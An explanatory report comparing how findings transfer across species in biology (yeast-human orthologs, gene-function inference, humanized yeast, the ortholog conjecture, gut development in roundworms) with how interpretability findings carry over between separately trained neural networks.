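# Conservation Across Species and Universality Across Neural Networks: How Far Findings Transfer and What That Does to the Pace of Understanding

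## Two reasons why a finding might carry over

Biologists study yeast, flies and mice partly to learn about people. Similarly, AI researchers study the inside of one artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, partly to learn about others. Both kinds of research depend on transferability, the degree to which a finding about one species or network holds in another.

A gene in baker's yeast, a single-celled fungus, helped to explain a human cancer. The gene, MSH2, makes a protein that helps cells find copying errors in their DNA. People who inherit a damaged version of the human counterpart accumulate these errors faster, and many develop colon cancer. Cherry, Sherlock and Engel (2026), in *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, count MSH2 among the examples that justified building a public reference collection on yeast genes in the 1990s. Biologists expected good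 records of yeast genes to help them interpret the human genome.

Biologists will still be able to study yeast in thirty years, but neural networks are replaced much sooner. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced many of the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a network that generates text. The company retired it less than a year later, on February 19, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The researchers' findings are now useful in practice mainly to the extent that they hold in later networks.

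### Genes and their relatives

A gene is a stretch of DNA. Most of the genes in this report's biological examples carry the instructions for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds up and does some job in the cell. Cells read these instructions three letters at a time. The genetic code is the mapping from each triplet, or codon, to one of twenty amino acids or to "stop".

When one species splits into two, both inherit its genes. Genes that descend from the same ancestral gene are homologous, and homologous genes separated by a species split are orthologs, such as yeast MSH2 and human MSH2. A gene can also duplicate within a single lineage, and the resulting copies are paralogs. For example, the yeast genes IRA1 and IRA2 are paralogs of each other, and each is an ortholog of the human gene NF1. Damage to NF1 causes the tumour disorder neurofibromatosis.

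Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues (2022), in *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, count 2,146 yeast genes with human orthologs, but 3,942 human genes with yeast orthologs. The human count is higher because gene duplication left the human lineage with extra copies of many of these genes.

Conservation is the persistence of a gene, function or trait in lineages that have separated, as those of yeast and humans did about a billion years ago. It is the reason biologists study model organisms, species they examine partly to learn about others. Kachroo and colleagues note that all organisms share genes because they descend from a common ancestor. The yeast review *From beer to breadboards* describes a further expectation, called the ortholog–function hypothesis, that orthologs do the same or similar jobs in distant species. Kachroo and colleagues nevertheless urge caution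 in extrapolating from yeast to people.

### Networks and their parts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. For a whole layer this is

h = φ(W · h_prev + b)

where h_prev holds the numbers coming in, W the weights, b the constants and h the numbers going out. A common choice for φ replaces negative values with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 5. The numbers in h are the layer's activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay put once training is over.

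Training begins with random weights. A program then repeatedly feeds the network data, measures its error on an objective (such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The arrangement of layers and connections is called the architecture. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the starting weights. Two networks with the same data, objective and architecture but different seeds are as closely related as separately trained networks can be.

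Individual neurons are often poor units of study. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore usually work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires more than correlation, and counts a structure as a feature only if changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour in the matching way.

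The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good small example. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. They also illustrate a circuit, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them and carry out a computation. A full curve detector has strong positive weights to simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the curve, and negative weights to detectors for the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues set such weights by hand from their understanding of the circuit, and the artificial version largely reproduced the original's behaviour.

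### The universality claim of 2020

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make three claims that they label speculative. The first two are that features and circuits exist within a network and that researchers can study them rigorously. The third is universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," where "models" means trained networks. They acknowledged that they were stating a strong version of something that might be false. They cited as a precedent the biologist Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 was right that cells are the units of living things but badly wrong about how cells form.

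The evidence in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" was thin, and the paper called it anecdotal. It reported curve detectors in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The same four networks also had high-low frequency detectors, a less obvious feature that responds to fine texture on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. These detectors seem to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. A couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet.

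That is a short list, and it comes from the early layers of vision networks, where agreement is least surprising because researchers already accepted that the first layer learns simple edge-like filters. Olah and colleagues conceded that their cases might be exceptions. Earlier work had found neurons in different networks whose activity was correlated, but they noted that a fur detector and a dog detector would also be correlated without being the same feature. They said better evidence would require characterising several features properly, showing that those same features recur in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Later researchers have tried to do this, and the section on recurring features covers their results.

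"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" uses a thought experiment to explain why it matters whether findings carry over. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles (the working parts inside a cell) and proteins, biologists might study only the cells of a few important species, rather than cells in general. Likewise, if every animal had an unrelated anatomy, anatomists might seriously study only humans and a couple of domestic animals.

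If universality holds in the strongest sense for neural networks, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every network. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of networks that matter to society, study each from scratch, and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. It is also possible that some lessons carry over and others do not. "Zoom In" argues that circuits research would survive in all three cases, though the kind of research would differ. Given how quickly Claude 3.5 Haiku was replaced, studying each network from scratch would probably take a lot of repeated work.

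Researchers have since split the claim into strong and weak forms, but they don't all define them the same way. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" for networks that arrive at the same algorithms but encode them differently, and "strong universality" for networks whose internal representations also converge. They find the weak form better supported. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), following Bereska and Gavves, defines strong universality as the existence of basic building blocks that every network must converge on, and weak universality as similar features among networks that share a task, a dataset and an architecture. Under this second definition of weak universality, the similarity comes entirely from the shared conditions of training.

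### Inheritance and common pressure

Yeast and humans both have MSH2 because they inherited it from a common ancestor. The curve detectors in AlexNet and VGG19 were not inherited this way, since each network started from its own random weights and developed its detectors during training. Engineers do reuse datasets, designs and training techniques across projects, but these influence how a network's weights form without passing on the weights themselves.

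If separately trained networks resemble each other, the likely reason is that similar data, objectives and architectures push training towards similar solutions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys reports of similar representations across random starting points, network widths, architectures, datasets and even objectives. It raises the possibility that the internal structure of networks mainly reflects the structure of the data, in which case studying a network is partly studying the world that produced its training set.

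Biologists call this kind of similarity convergence. It arises independently under similar pressures, without inheritance from a common source. Bats and dolphins, for example, evolved echolocation separately. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) compares feature universality to convergence because in both cases an optimisation process, evolution or training, produces the same result several times.

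Olah added caveats to the comparison with biology. The famous biological cases are convergences of capability, such as flight, and it is unsurprising that two networks trained to recognise dogs both do so. A recurring feature is an internal property, closer to two organisms independently evolving the same chemical. A recurring circuit is more specific still, and he likened it to the same mutation arising several times. This gives a reason to expect circuits to recur less reliably than features, and features less reliably than abilities.

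Olah, a layman in biology, called the 2021 piece a rough note and warned that he might not stand by it on reflection. Its other analogies vary in quality. He compared neurons that respond to unrelated things with genes that have several unrelated effects, and features with species competing for a niche inside the network. The most instructive analogy, which he could not make work, is with gene duplication, where a spare copy of a gene is free to take on a new role. In some of the largest vision networks he had examined, the generic high-low frequency detector seemed to split into several finer-grained ones. But gene duplication begins with an actual copying event, whereas the finer detectors come straight out of training, with no generic detector to copy.

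### What each cause predicts

Charles Darwin noticed that some shared traits reveal more about ancestry than others, and he called adaptive similarities "almost valueless" for working out who descends from whom. Sober (2010) gives two examples in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin*. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which are useless to humans, so the best explanation is that both inherited them from a common ancestor. Sharks and dolphins share a torpedo shape, but large swimming predators would probably evolve that shape whether or not they were related.

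Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put this into mathematics, and their result can be turned around to give the chance that a finding carries over. Suppose a biologist finds trait X in species B and asks whether species A has it too. Let p be the background probability that a species has X, r the rate at which the trait changes, and t the time since the two lineages split. In one of their simplest models, the probability that A has X, given that B does, is

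- p + (1 − p)e^(−2rt), if A and B share an ancestor;
- p, if they do not.

The factor e^(−2rt) measures how much of the ancestral state has survived along both branches. If it is one half, finding an arbitrary detail with p = 0.01 in B raises the chance of finding it in A to about 50 percent when the species are related, and leaves it at 1 percent when they are not. For a trait that conditions strongly favour, with p = 0.9, the chances are 95 and 90 percent, so descent makes little difference.

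Sober and Steel wrote about species, but two networks trained from scratch correspond to their case without a common ancestor. Whether a finding carries over then depends entirely on p, which here reflects how strongly the data, objective and architecture favour the feature. Nobody knows p in advance, but finding the feature in one network is some evidence that p is high, and finding it in ten is much stronger evidence. This is a good reason to check several networks before claiming that a feature is general.

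The formula also limits how long inheritance alone can preserve a similarity. As t grows, e^(−2rt) shrinks towards zero, so over a billion years a similarity in a freely drifting detail will disappear. Ancient similarities survive where change is slow, and change is often slow because it does harm. Sober and Steel show that when selection keeps a trait from changing, sharing that trait can be stronger evidence of ancestry than sharing a neutral one, so Darwin's remark was too sweeping. Their examples are the genetic code and the common framework of bones in the human hand, the bat's wing and the horse's leg. Conserved genes such as MSH2 have plausibly persisted for both reasons, since descent supplied the gene and selection has removed broken versions.

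The genetic code is the clearest case of an inherited detail that could have been otherwise. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, puts the number of possible codes above 10^84. The actual code limits the damage from copying and reading errors better than all but about one in a million shuffled versions, yet billions of possible codes would do better still. Francis Crick's "frozen accident" explanation was that once a cell's proteins depend on one code, changing any entry corrupts many proteins at once. Engineered exceptions fit this account fairly well. Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026), in *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, removed 13 of the 64 codons from several important genes in an alga's chloroplast, and the alga still lived and photosynthesised. But *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* notes that organisms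 with recoded genomes are measurably less fit.

This frozen genetic code is a large part of why biological transfer is so convenient. Nearly all life uses it, so a cell of one species can read and translate a gene from almost any other, as *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism* points out. A biologist can put a human gene into yeast and see whether it works.

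Separately trained networks have no counterpart to this shared dictionary. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Training therefore favors no particular order, and a researcher can't infer anything about neuron 379 in one network from neuron 379 in another trained with a different seed. Researchers first have to find the corresponding feature, and that search can introduce errors.

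Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that two networks that solve the same task must be more alike the harder the task is, because a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task. They prove that if the activations of two networks already match, up to a linear transformation, in two neighbouring layers, then at least a fraction m/d of the individual neurons in the earlier layer also match. Here d is the number of neurons in that layer, and m is the fewest neurons that any solution to the task can use there. If the task needs 300 neurons and the layer has 1,000, at least 30 percent must correspond one to one, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the other 700.

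Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for hard tasks. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, because the guarantee is strongest for networks with only as many neurons as the task requires and weakens as layers grow wider. Still, the theorem makes the general prediction more precise: networks under a common pressure should share the parts that the task uses, while the rest depends on the random seed.

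The two causes also suggest different ways to judge how far apart two systems are. For species, the natural measure is the time since their last common ancestor, adjusted for how fast the trait changes. For separately trained networks, it is the difference in training conditions, so a finding may fail to carry over to a network's successor simply because the developers changed the training data.

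### Convergence in species, descent in networks

Both reasons apply in each field. Convergence occurs even in the genetic code. Among 23 variant codes that Koonin discusses, eight involve a stop codon that has acquired a new role, and since only three stop codons exist, the same changes must have happened independently in different groups. So a biologist who finds the same unusual feature in two species cannot assume that both inherited it.

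Descent among networks is common too. Developers often fine-tune a copy of a trained network, which means training it further, or compress the network into a smaller one. A fine-tuned copy starts with all of its parent's weights, including the arbitrary details. Its neuron 379 begins as the parent's neuron 379, so a researcher can look for it in the same place. Shared descent also seems to help when researchers train one network to describe another's activations in words. Barez and colleagues write that such an explainer usually works better when it starts as a copy of the network it is meant to explain than when it starts from a different one.

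## How biologists carry a finding from one species to another

Because yeast and humans share an ancestor, biologists have reason to expect that a finding in yeast will hold in people. They still have to work out which human gene corresponds to which yeast gene, and whether the two have kept the same function for a billion years. They do most of this work on computers, using results from earlier experiments in other species. They can also test a match directly by putting the human gene into a yeast cell that lacks its own version.

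### From similar sequences to a gene tree

Biologists begin by comparing sequences. A search program such as BLAST lines up one protein's chain of amino acids against every protein in a database. It scores each alignment, adding points for identical or chemically similar amino acids and subtracting points for mismatches and gaps. In a large database some unrelated proteins will score fairly well by luck, so the program also estimates how many matches at least this good would appear by chance:

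E = m · n · 2^(−S)

Here m is the length of the protein, n is the total length of the database, and S is the score in a standard unit, bits. If a biologist searches a database of ten million amino acids with a protein 300 amino acids long, a score of 32 gives an E of about 0.7, so chance alone would produce roughly one such match. A score of 50 gives an E of about 0.000003, which makes common descent a far better explanation than chance. Convergence is also unlikely, because it would have to produce the same amino acids in the same order over a long stretch.

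The test gets weaker as relatives get more distant. Human and yeast orthologs share 32 percent of their amino acids on average, but some pairs share only 9 percent. Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012) point out in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* that at 10 to 20 percent, it is hard to tell whether two genes are related at all. For such cases, Langschied, Bordin and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Quest for Orthologs in the Era of Biodiversity Genomics* comparing predicted protein structures, since proteins can keep similar shapes after their sequences no longer look alike.

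A good match shows only that two genes are homologous. The quickest way to find orthologs is to search in both directions and keep the pairs in which each gene is the other's best match. Garge, Laurent and colleagues (2020) took some of the human–yeast pairs in *Systematic Humanization of the Yeast Cytoskeleton* from a database that relies on two-way searches.

Two-way searches can go wrong when genes have duplicated. Langschied and colleagues illustrate the relationships with a gene that duplicated into copies X and Y before humans and mice diverged. Human X and mouse X are orthologs, but human X and mouse Y are paralogs, even though they are in different species, because the duplication separated them.

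If humans later lost Y and mice lost X, human X and mouse Y would be each other's best match, and a two-way search would wrongly report them as orthologs. A gene tree can reveal this mistake if another species, such as the cow, kept both copies, because human X will sit next to cow X on the tree and mouse Y next to cow Y.

To build the tree, a program aligns the family's sequences and works out the branching order that would account for their differences. The length of a branch is the number of amino acid changes along it. The program then compares the gene tree with the known species tree. If a fork matches a split between species, the program labels it a speciation, and the genes on either side are orthologs. If the same species appear on both sides, it labels the fork a duplication. Some genes have also moved between lineages, for instance from the bacteria that became mitochondria, and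 the program gives those forks a separate label.

### What ATG7 does, inferred from mice and yeast

With the tree in place, biologists can add what they know from experiments. Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, did this for nearly every human gene that codes for a protein. They used experimental records written in the terms of the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing gene functions. To create these records, trained biologists called curators read published experiments and attach terms to the genes concerned. The terms describe what a protein does chemically, where in the cell it works, or what larger process it contributes to. By March 2022 there were 713,330 experimental records, of which only about a fifth concerned human genes.

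The human gene ATG7 shows how the inference works. It is one of ten human genes in a family whose proteins mostly activate small protein tags, which the cell attaches to other proteins to regulate them. ATG7 activates the tags ATG8 and ATG12, which take part in autophagy, the process by which a cell digests and recycles its own parts.

On the family tree, the ATG7 branch is older than the last common ancestor of yeasts, plants, animals and all other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Separate experiments have shown that the mouse and baker's yeast versions of the gene activate ATG8. The two lineages probably inherited this activity from an ancestral ATG7, since they are unlikely to have acquired it separately. Human ATG7 descends from the same ancestral gene, so the curators infer that it also activates ATG8. They infer the activation of ATG12 in the same way.

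The tree also shows how functions changed. The family's ancestor probably transferred sulphur, as its bacterial relatives and the human gene MOCS3 still do. The curators therefore record one lost function and two gained functions on the branch leading to ATG7. Another gene in the family, UBA7, activates a tag called ISG15, although it descends from a gene that activated the tag ubiquitin. Detailed earlier studies of these genes had reached the same conclusion. An older method, which gives a family only the functions that all its members share, had assigned no function to any of the ten genes.

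Under Feuermann and colleagues' rules for these reconstructions, curators can place a gain on a branch only if somebody has demonstrated the function in at least one living descendant. They record a loss if an experiment has shown that a gene lacks the function, or if its protein lacks amino acids that the function requires. As a precaution, they sometimes also block inheritance after a duplication in poorly studied families. In terms of Sober and Steel's formula, the curators assume that r, the rate of change, is low for gene functions unless they see a sign otherwise.

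This takes a lot of human judgement. On average, the curators used 13 percent of the available terms for biological processes and about a quarter of those for chemical function and location. Many of the discarded terms repeated one another or described distant consequences of what a gene does. For example, switching off a gene that detects viruses will change the output of many immune signals, and separate papers may report each change as a function of the gene.

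### The size and reliability of the human compendium

The finished compendium draws on 6,333 gene families and lists 68,667 functions. It covers 17,079 human genes, about 82 percent of those that code for proteins. The first drafts of the human genome, published in 2001, gave a possible function for only 40 to 58 percent of genes, and usually just one broad category for each.

Experiments on the human gene support 38 percent of the functions. The other 62 percent are inferred from related genes, either in other species or elsewhere in the human genome (paralogs). About half of these inferred functions, 21,098 or 31 percent of the compendium, are supported only by experiments in model organisms, with none on the human gene or any human paralog.

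Mouse experiments support about 60 percent of the functions. Experiments on the bacterium *E. coli*, whose lineage separated from ours around four billion years ago, support about 3 percent. These shares overlap because experiments in several species can support the same function. They reflect not only how closely each species is related to us but also how much biologists have studied it, and they have studied some species far more thoroughly than others.

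The 82 percent figure counts a gene as covered if it has at least one recorded function, so many covered genes are only partly described. Roughly 30 percent of human genes have either no entry or entries of only one kind, such as where the protein is found in the cell but not what it does there. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, report that a second version covers 84 percent of genes, but only 47 percent have entries of all three kinds. The same trees cover 78 percent of genes in the average vertebrate and 43 percent in the average plant, largely because more experiments have been done on vertebrates.

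The descriptions can also be coarse. Eighteen human genes in one family of liver-type enzymes, the cytochromes P450, are described as processing foreign chemicals, a function inherited from an ancestor that lived more than a billion years ago. This is correct, but the enzymes have since specialised in different chemicals, and the vocabulary has no terms for those specialities. A doctor who wants to know which enzyme breaks down a particular drug would learn little from the entry.

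There is no complete list of correct gene functions to check inferences against, so Feuermann and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing the inferences that were public in October 2019 with experiments that curators had recorded by March 2022. The new experiments confirmed 2,354 of the inferences. Fifty-four new experiments reported that a gene lacked some function. Three of these seemed to contradict an inference, but on inspection none did.

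The researchers also checked a random 500 of the 4,809 inferences that curators had deleted in the meantime. Most had gone because a more informative term made them redundant. Seven were wrong and another 20 were doubtful. Scaled up to all the deletions, that gives between 67 and 260 errors, so

reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + errors)

comes to 2,354/2,614, or 90 percent, at the low end and 2,354/2,421, or 97 percent, at the high end.

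This range is probably somewhat optimistic. Biologists rarely publish evidence that a gene lacks a function, and Feuermann and colleagues acknowledge that 54 negative results are too few to reveal the true error rate. The new experiments also confirmed only about 11 percent of the 21,145 inferences for the genes in question, and they neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the rest. The formula leaves out any errors that nobody has noticed yet.

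One of the most common mistakes they found was assuming that genes separated by an old duplication still had the same function. The human genes CPT1A and CPT1B make enzymes that help mitochondria handle fats. The curators had assigned the same activity to their paralog CPT1C, but its protein works in a different part of the cell and carries out a different reaction.

### Human genes in yeast cells

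Biologists directly tested whether human and yeast genes correspond well before they had either genome. The best-known case is cdc2, a gene that fission yeast needs to divide. Fission yeast is only distantly related to baker's yeast. *Using genetics to understand biology* describes mutants in which cdc2 fails at high temperature, so the cells keep growing without dividing and become very long.

In 1982 the British geneticist Paul Nurse showed that cdc2 was equivalent to CDC28, a gene that Lee Hartwell had studied in baker's yeast. Nurse wondered whether other kinds of cell had an equivalent gene too. According to Cancer Research UK's *From yeast to sea urchins* (2014), some of his new colleagues at a London cancer institute could not see what yeast had to do with cancer.

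In *Complementation used to clone a human homologue* (1987), Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse introduced a large collection of human genes into fission yeast with a defective cdc2 gene and selected the cells that could divide again. These cells carried a human gene, CDK1, that performed the function of the defective yeast gene. Lee and Nurse concluded that yeast and humans probably share parts of the mechanism that controls cell division.

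Lee and Nurse then compared the two sequences. Nurse recalls in *A Journey in science* that over 60 percent of the amino acids were identical and that the two proteins differed in length by a single amino acid. Lee and Nurse had picked the human gene out of the collection for what it could do in a yeast cell, without searching for a similar sequence, so the close match was a second, largely independent sign that the genes were the same.

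Kataoka and colleagues had managed a similar swap two years earlier. They rescued yeast that lacked its RAS genes by using a human RAS gene or a human–yeast hybrid, according to *Efforts to make and apply humanized yeast* (Laurent, Young and colleagues, 2015). A few successes like these do not show how often such a swap would work, because researchers naturally try the most promising genes first.

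Kachroo and colleagues describe a much larger test that their group published in 2015. The team chose genes that yeast cannot live without and that have exactly one counterpart in each species, so that no spare copy could mask a failure. They removed the yeast gene or switched it off, supplied the human gene, and checked whether the yeast grew. Some human genes were toxic to yeast until the researchers reduced their activity. Of 414 human genes that gave a clear result, 176 (43 percent) kept the yeast alive. Adding earlier published cases raised the count to 200 of 424 (47 percent).

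The group then tested which of 104 properties of the genes predicted success. Sequence similarity helped mainly when it was above 50 percent identity or below 20 percent. Most pairs fell in between, where it was a poor predictor.

A gene's pathway or protein complex was a much better guide. Of 19 genes tested in the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol in humans, a closely related molecule in yeast), 17 could be swapped. The researchers also tested 13 genes from three large complexes, one that helps proteins fold and two that start the copying of DNA, and none could be swapped. A classifier that combined several properties ranked a replaceable gene above an irreplaceable one in roughly four out of five pairs.

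The proteasome, a barrel-shaped machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, helps explain this pattern. Human versions of 21 of its 28 tested parts worked in yeast, and the seven that failed were in two clusters of neighbouring parts. Changing a single amino acid made one of the failed human parts work. The altered part still worked after the researchers disabled its chemical activity, which yeast can do without. So the original human part had probably failed because it did not fit its yeast neighbours.

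The same group simulated two proteins that bind each other and evolve together. When selection kept the pair binding, each protein could often still bind the other's distant ancestor, even after most of the sequence had changed. Without that selection, the ability quickly disappeared. This may explain why a human protein that shares only a third of its amino acids with the yeast version can still replace it.

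Later experiments gave lower success rates for some groups of genes. Garge and colleagues tested 50 human genes for the cytoskeleton, the scaffolding that gives a cell its shape, and found that 13 could replace their yeast counterparts. They reported a range of 12 to 47 percent across the systematic studies. Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020), in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence*, studied yeast genes that have several human counterparts. The human copies most likely to work had changed least, kept more of their ancestral partners and stayed in the same part of the cell. By 2022 Kachroo and colleagues had counted 718 human genes that work in yeast.

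A failed swap doesn't prove that a gene's function has changed. The human gene PCNA, which helps copy DNA, fails in baker's yeast but works in fission yeast, so the outcome depends on the host as well as the gene. Another human gene, UROS, was toxic under an artificial switch but worked once researchers put it under yeast's own control.

Even a successful swap doesn't show that the human gene does everything the yeast gene did, because the usual test is only whether the yeast grows in favorable laboratory conditions. Garge and colleagues found that the human cytoskeleton genes that kept yeast alive differed in how well they supported mating, spore formation and normal cell shape.

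The replacement rate of about half is consistent with the compendium's reliability of 90 to 97 percent because the two figures measure different things. A curator checks whether a fairly general description of a yeast gene is also true of the human one, while the swap requires the human protein to work with unfamiliar yeast proteins. A human protein can therefore do the same job as its yeast counterpart and still fail to replace it.

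### The dispute over orthologs and paralogs

When biologists infer a gene's function from a related gene in another species, they have traditionally trusted orthologs more than paralogs. They reason that a gene with no spare copy can't easily lose its function, because the cell still needs it, whereas the duplication that produces paralogs leaves a spare copy that is free to change.

This assumption seemed so sensible that hardly anyone had tested it on a large scale. Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011) did so with human and mouse genes in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, and got the opposite result. They compared 2,579 pairs of orthologs and 21,771 pairs of paralogs, measuring how much each pair's Gene Ontology records overlapped. Two paralogs within the same species were often more alike in function than a human gene and its mouse ortholog.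 Orthologs whose sequences were 99 percent identical were no more alike in function than those whose sequences were 51 percent identical.

Nehrt and colleagues gave the gene MAP4K2 as an example. The human and mouse proteins share 94 percent of their amino acids, but their recorded functions overlapped by just 5 percent. The human gene's recorded functions overlapped by 82 percent with those of a human paralog. They concluded that a protein's function depends more on the cell in which it works than on its ancestry. If so, a well-studied human paralog would often be a better guide to a human gene than experiments on the mouse ortholog, and biologists would have to revise many predictions.

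In the MAP4K2 example, curators had attached 45 terms to the human gene and only 13 to the mouse gene, so the overlap was bound to be low, whatever the two genes do. Nehrt and colleagues knew that uneven records could mislead them, so they reran the analysis in several ways, for instance by excluding pairs whose records came from the same paper, and found the same pattern.

Altenhoff and colleagues went further, comparing 395,328 pairs of genes from 13 species. The functions of two paralogs in the same species came from the same article about 40 times as often as those of two orthologs. Laboratories tend to study related genes in one species together, using the same methods and wording, which makes the genes look more alike. Even different papers gave more similar results if they shared an author. Altenhoff and colleagues therefore removed every pair of genes whose papers had an author in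 common. They also corrected for differences in how often curators use each term in each species, and for the similarity expected between two randomly chosen genes.

After these corrections, orthologs were slightly more similar in function than other homologs. In a comparison of baker's yeast with fission yeast, the similarity score was 0.36 for one-to-one orthologs and 0.20 for other homologs. Sequence similarity was still a very poor predictor of functional similarity, as Nehrt and colleagues had found.

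Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, rejected the data altogether. They examined 31 pairs of human and mouse orthologs that had identical proteins and had been studied in the same papers. In eight pairs, the two genes had no recorded function in common, either because experimenters had asked different questions in the two species or because curators had made a mistake. Since 2006, the recorded similarity of orthologs had also risen much faster than that of paralogs, which suggests that missing records explained much of the gap between them.

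Chen and Zhang instead measured gene activity in different tissues of eight mammals and the chicken. By this measure, orthologs were clearly more alike than paralogs within a species. A later study of gene activity, *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs*, supports this result.

On balance, the evidence now favours a weaker form of the traditional view: orthologs tend to be a better guide to function than paralogs, but the advantage is modest when researchers measure function from curated experiments. The clearest support comes from data on where genes are active, which is only part of what a gene does. Chen and Zhang disagree with Altenhoff and colleagues about whether any correction can make the Gene Ontology suitable for this test.

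The curators of the 2025 compendium also carry functions across gene duplications, treating each duplication as a reason to look for signs of change, so the compendium doesn't depend on a strict rule that orthologs keep their function and paralogs lose it. But the dispute raises a further doubt about the compendium's estimated reliability. Chen and Zhang found that some records labelled as experimental were inferences from a relative in another species, such as a human entry that came from work on a monkey gene. If such records are still entering the database, some of the 2,354 confirmations may be circular.

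## Where similarity between species misleads

Biologists can often work out what a human protein does from its relatives in other species. It is harder to predict what will happen to a person who lacks the protein or takes a drug that blocks it. The outcome also depends on when and where the body makes the protein, which other genes it works with, and how the body as a whole responds. All of these can differ between species even when the protein is nearly the same.

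### Similar proteins under different control

Cells control their genes largely with transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn a gene's activity up or down. Some attach to the promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell starts copying the gene. Others attach to enhancers, which can be farther away and usually act only in certain tissues or at certain times.

Transcription factors can bind to very different DNA sites in different species even when the factors themselves are similar. *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) describes a study in which Odom and colleagues compared human and mouse livers, using four transcription factors that have the same functions in both species. Depending on the factor, 41 to 89 percent of the promoters that bound it in one species did not bind it in the other. One human site that researchers have linked to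 diabetes is missing from the matching stretch of mouse DNA.

McColgan and DiFrisco explain why control regions are freer to change than proteins. A change to a protein has effects everywhere the body uses that protein, whereas a change to an enhancer usually affects one tissue or one period of life, so it is less likely to do serious harm. Many genes also have several enhancers with overlapping effects, so losing one may make little difference. In Sober and Steel's formula, r would be higher for control regions than for proteins.

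These changes can affect what a gene does. *Computational strategies for cross-species knowledge transfer and translational biomedicine* (Mancuso, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Han and colleagues, who found several human and mouse orthologs with very similar proteins but different functions, and traced the differences to control regions.

Studies can easily overestimate how much regulation has changed, though. The Mouse ENCODE consortium, which catalogued the working parts of the mouse genome, reported that gene activity in a mouse's heart was more like that in its brain or liver than like that in a human heart. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* recounts how Yoav Gilad of the University of Chicago challenged this. His reanalysis suggested that gene activity in mouse and human hearts is similar, and that much of the reported pattern was a batch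 effect, a difference that arises when laboratories process groups of samples separately. Individual attachment sites therefore seem to change faster than the overall patterns of gene activity they help produce.

### Three ways to make a worm's gut

Sometimes a trait stays the same while the genes that produce it change. Biologists call this developmental system drift. The term applies only to traits inherited from a common ancestor, because nobody would expect two species that evolved a trait separately to use the same genes.

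Broitman-Maduro and Maduro (2023), in *Evolutionary Change in Gut Specification in Caenorhabditis Centers on the GATA Factor*, review an unusually well-studied example. In the tiny roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the whole intestine descends from a single cell of the eight-cell embryo, called E. A relay of proteins commits this cell to making gut:

1. The mother supplies the egg with two proteins, SKN-1 and POP-1.
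2. SKN-1 switches on the genes *med-1* and *med-2* in the cell that will divide to produce E.
3. The MED proteins, with help from SKN-1 and POP-1, switch on *end-1* and *end-3* in E.
4. The END proteins switch on *elt-2*. The ELT-2 protein activates the genes that a working intestine needs, and keeps its own gene switched on for the rest of the worm's life.

If researchers delete both *end* genes, E produces muscle and skin instead of gut.

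The close relative *C. briggsae* develops in almost the same way and has the same relay. Its *med* genes even work in *C. elegans* worms that lack their own. But when researchers suppressed the two maternal proteins, the species reacted differently. The more distant *C. angaria* differed again:

| Species | Main relay | Without POP-1 | Without SKN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | SKN-1 → MED → END → ELT-2, with input from POP-1 | Too much gut | About 20% of embryos still make gut |
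| *C. briggsae* | The same | No gut | Almost no embryos make gut |
| *C. angaria* | POP-1 → ELT-3 → ELT-2 | No gut | No visible effect |

In *C. elegans*, either maternal protein is enough to produce at least some gut, whereas *C. briggsae* needs both. The difference probably comes from the control regions of the *end* genes. In *C. elegans*, the MED proteins have two attachment sites beside *end-1* and four beside *end-3*, but *C. briggsae* has only one beside each. When researchers removed some of these sites from *C. elegans*, the worms still made a normal gut. If the worms also lost POP-1, they made none, as happens in *C. briggsae* without POP-1.

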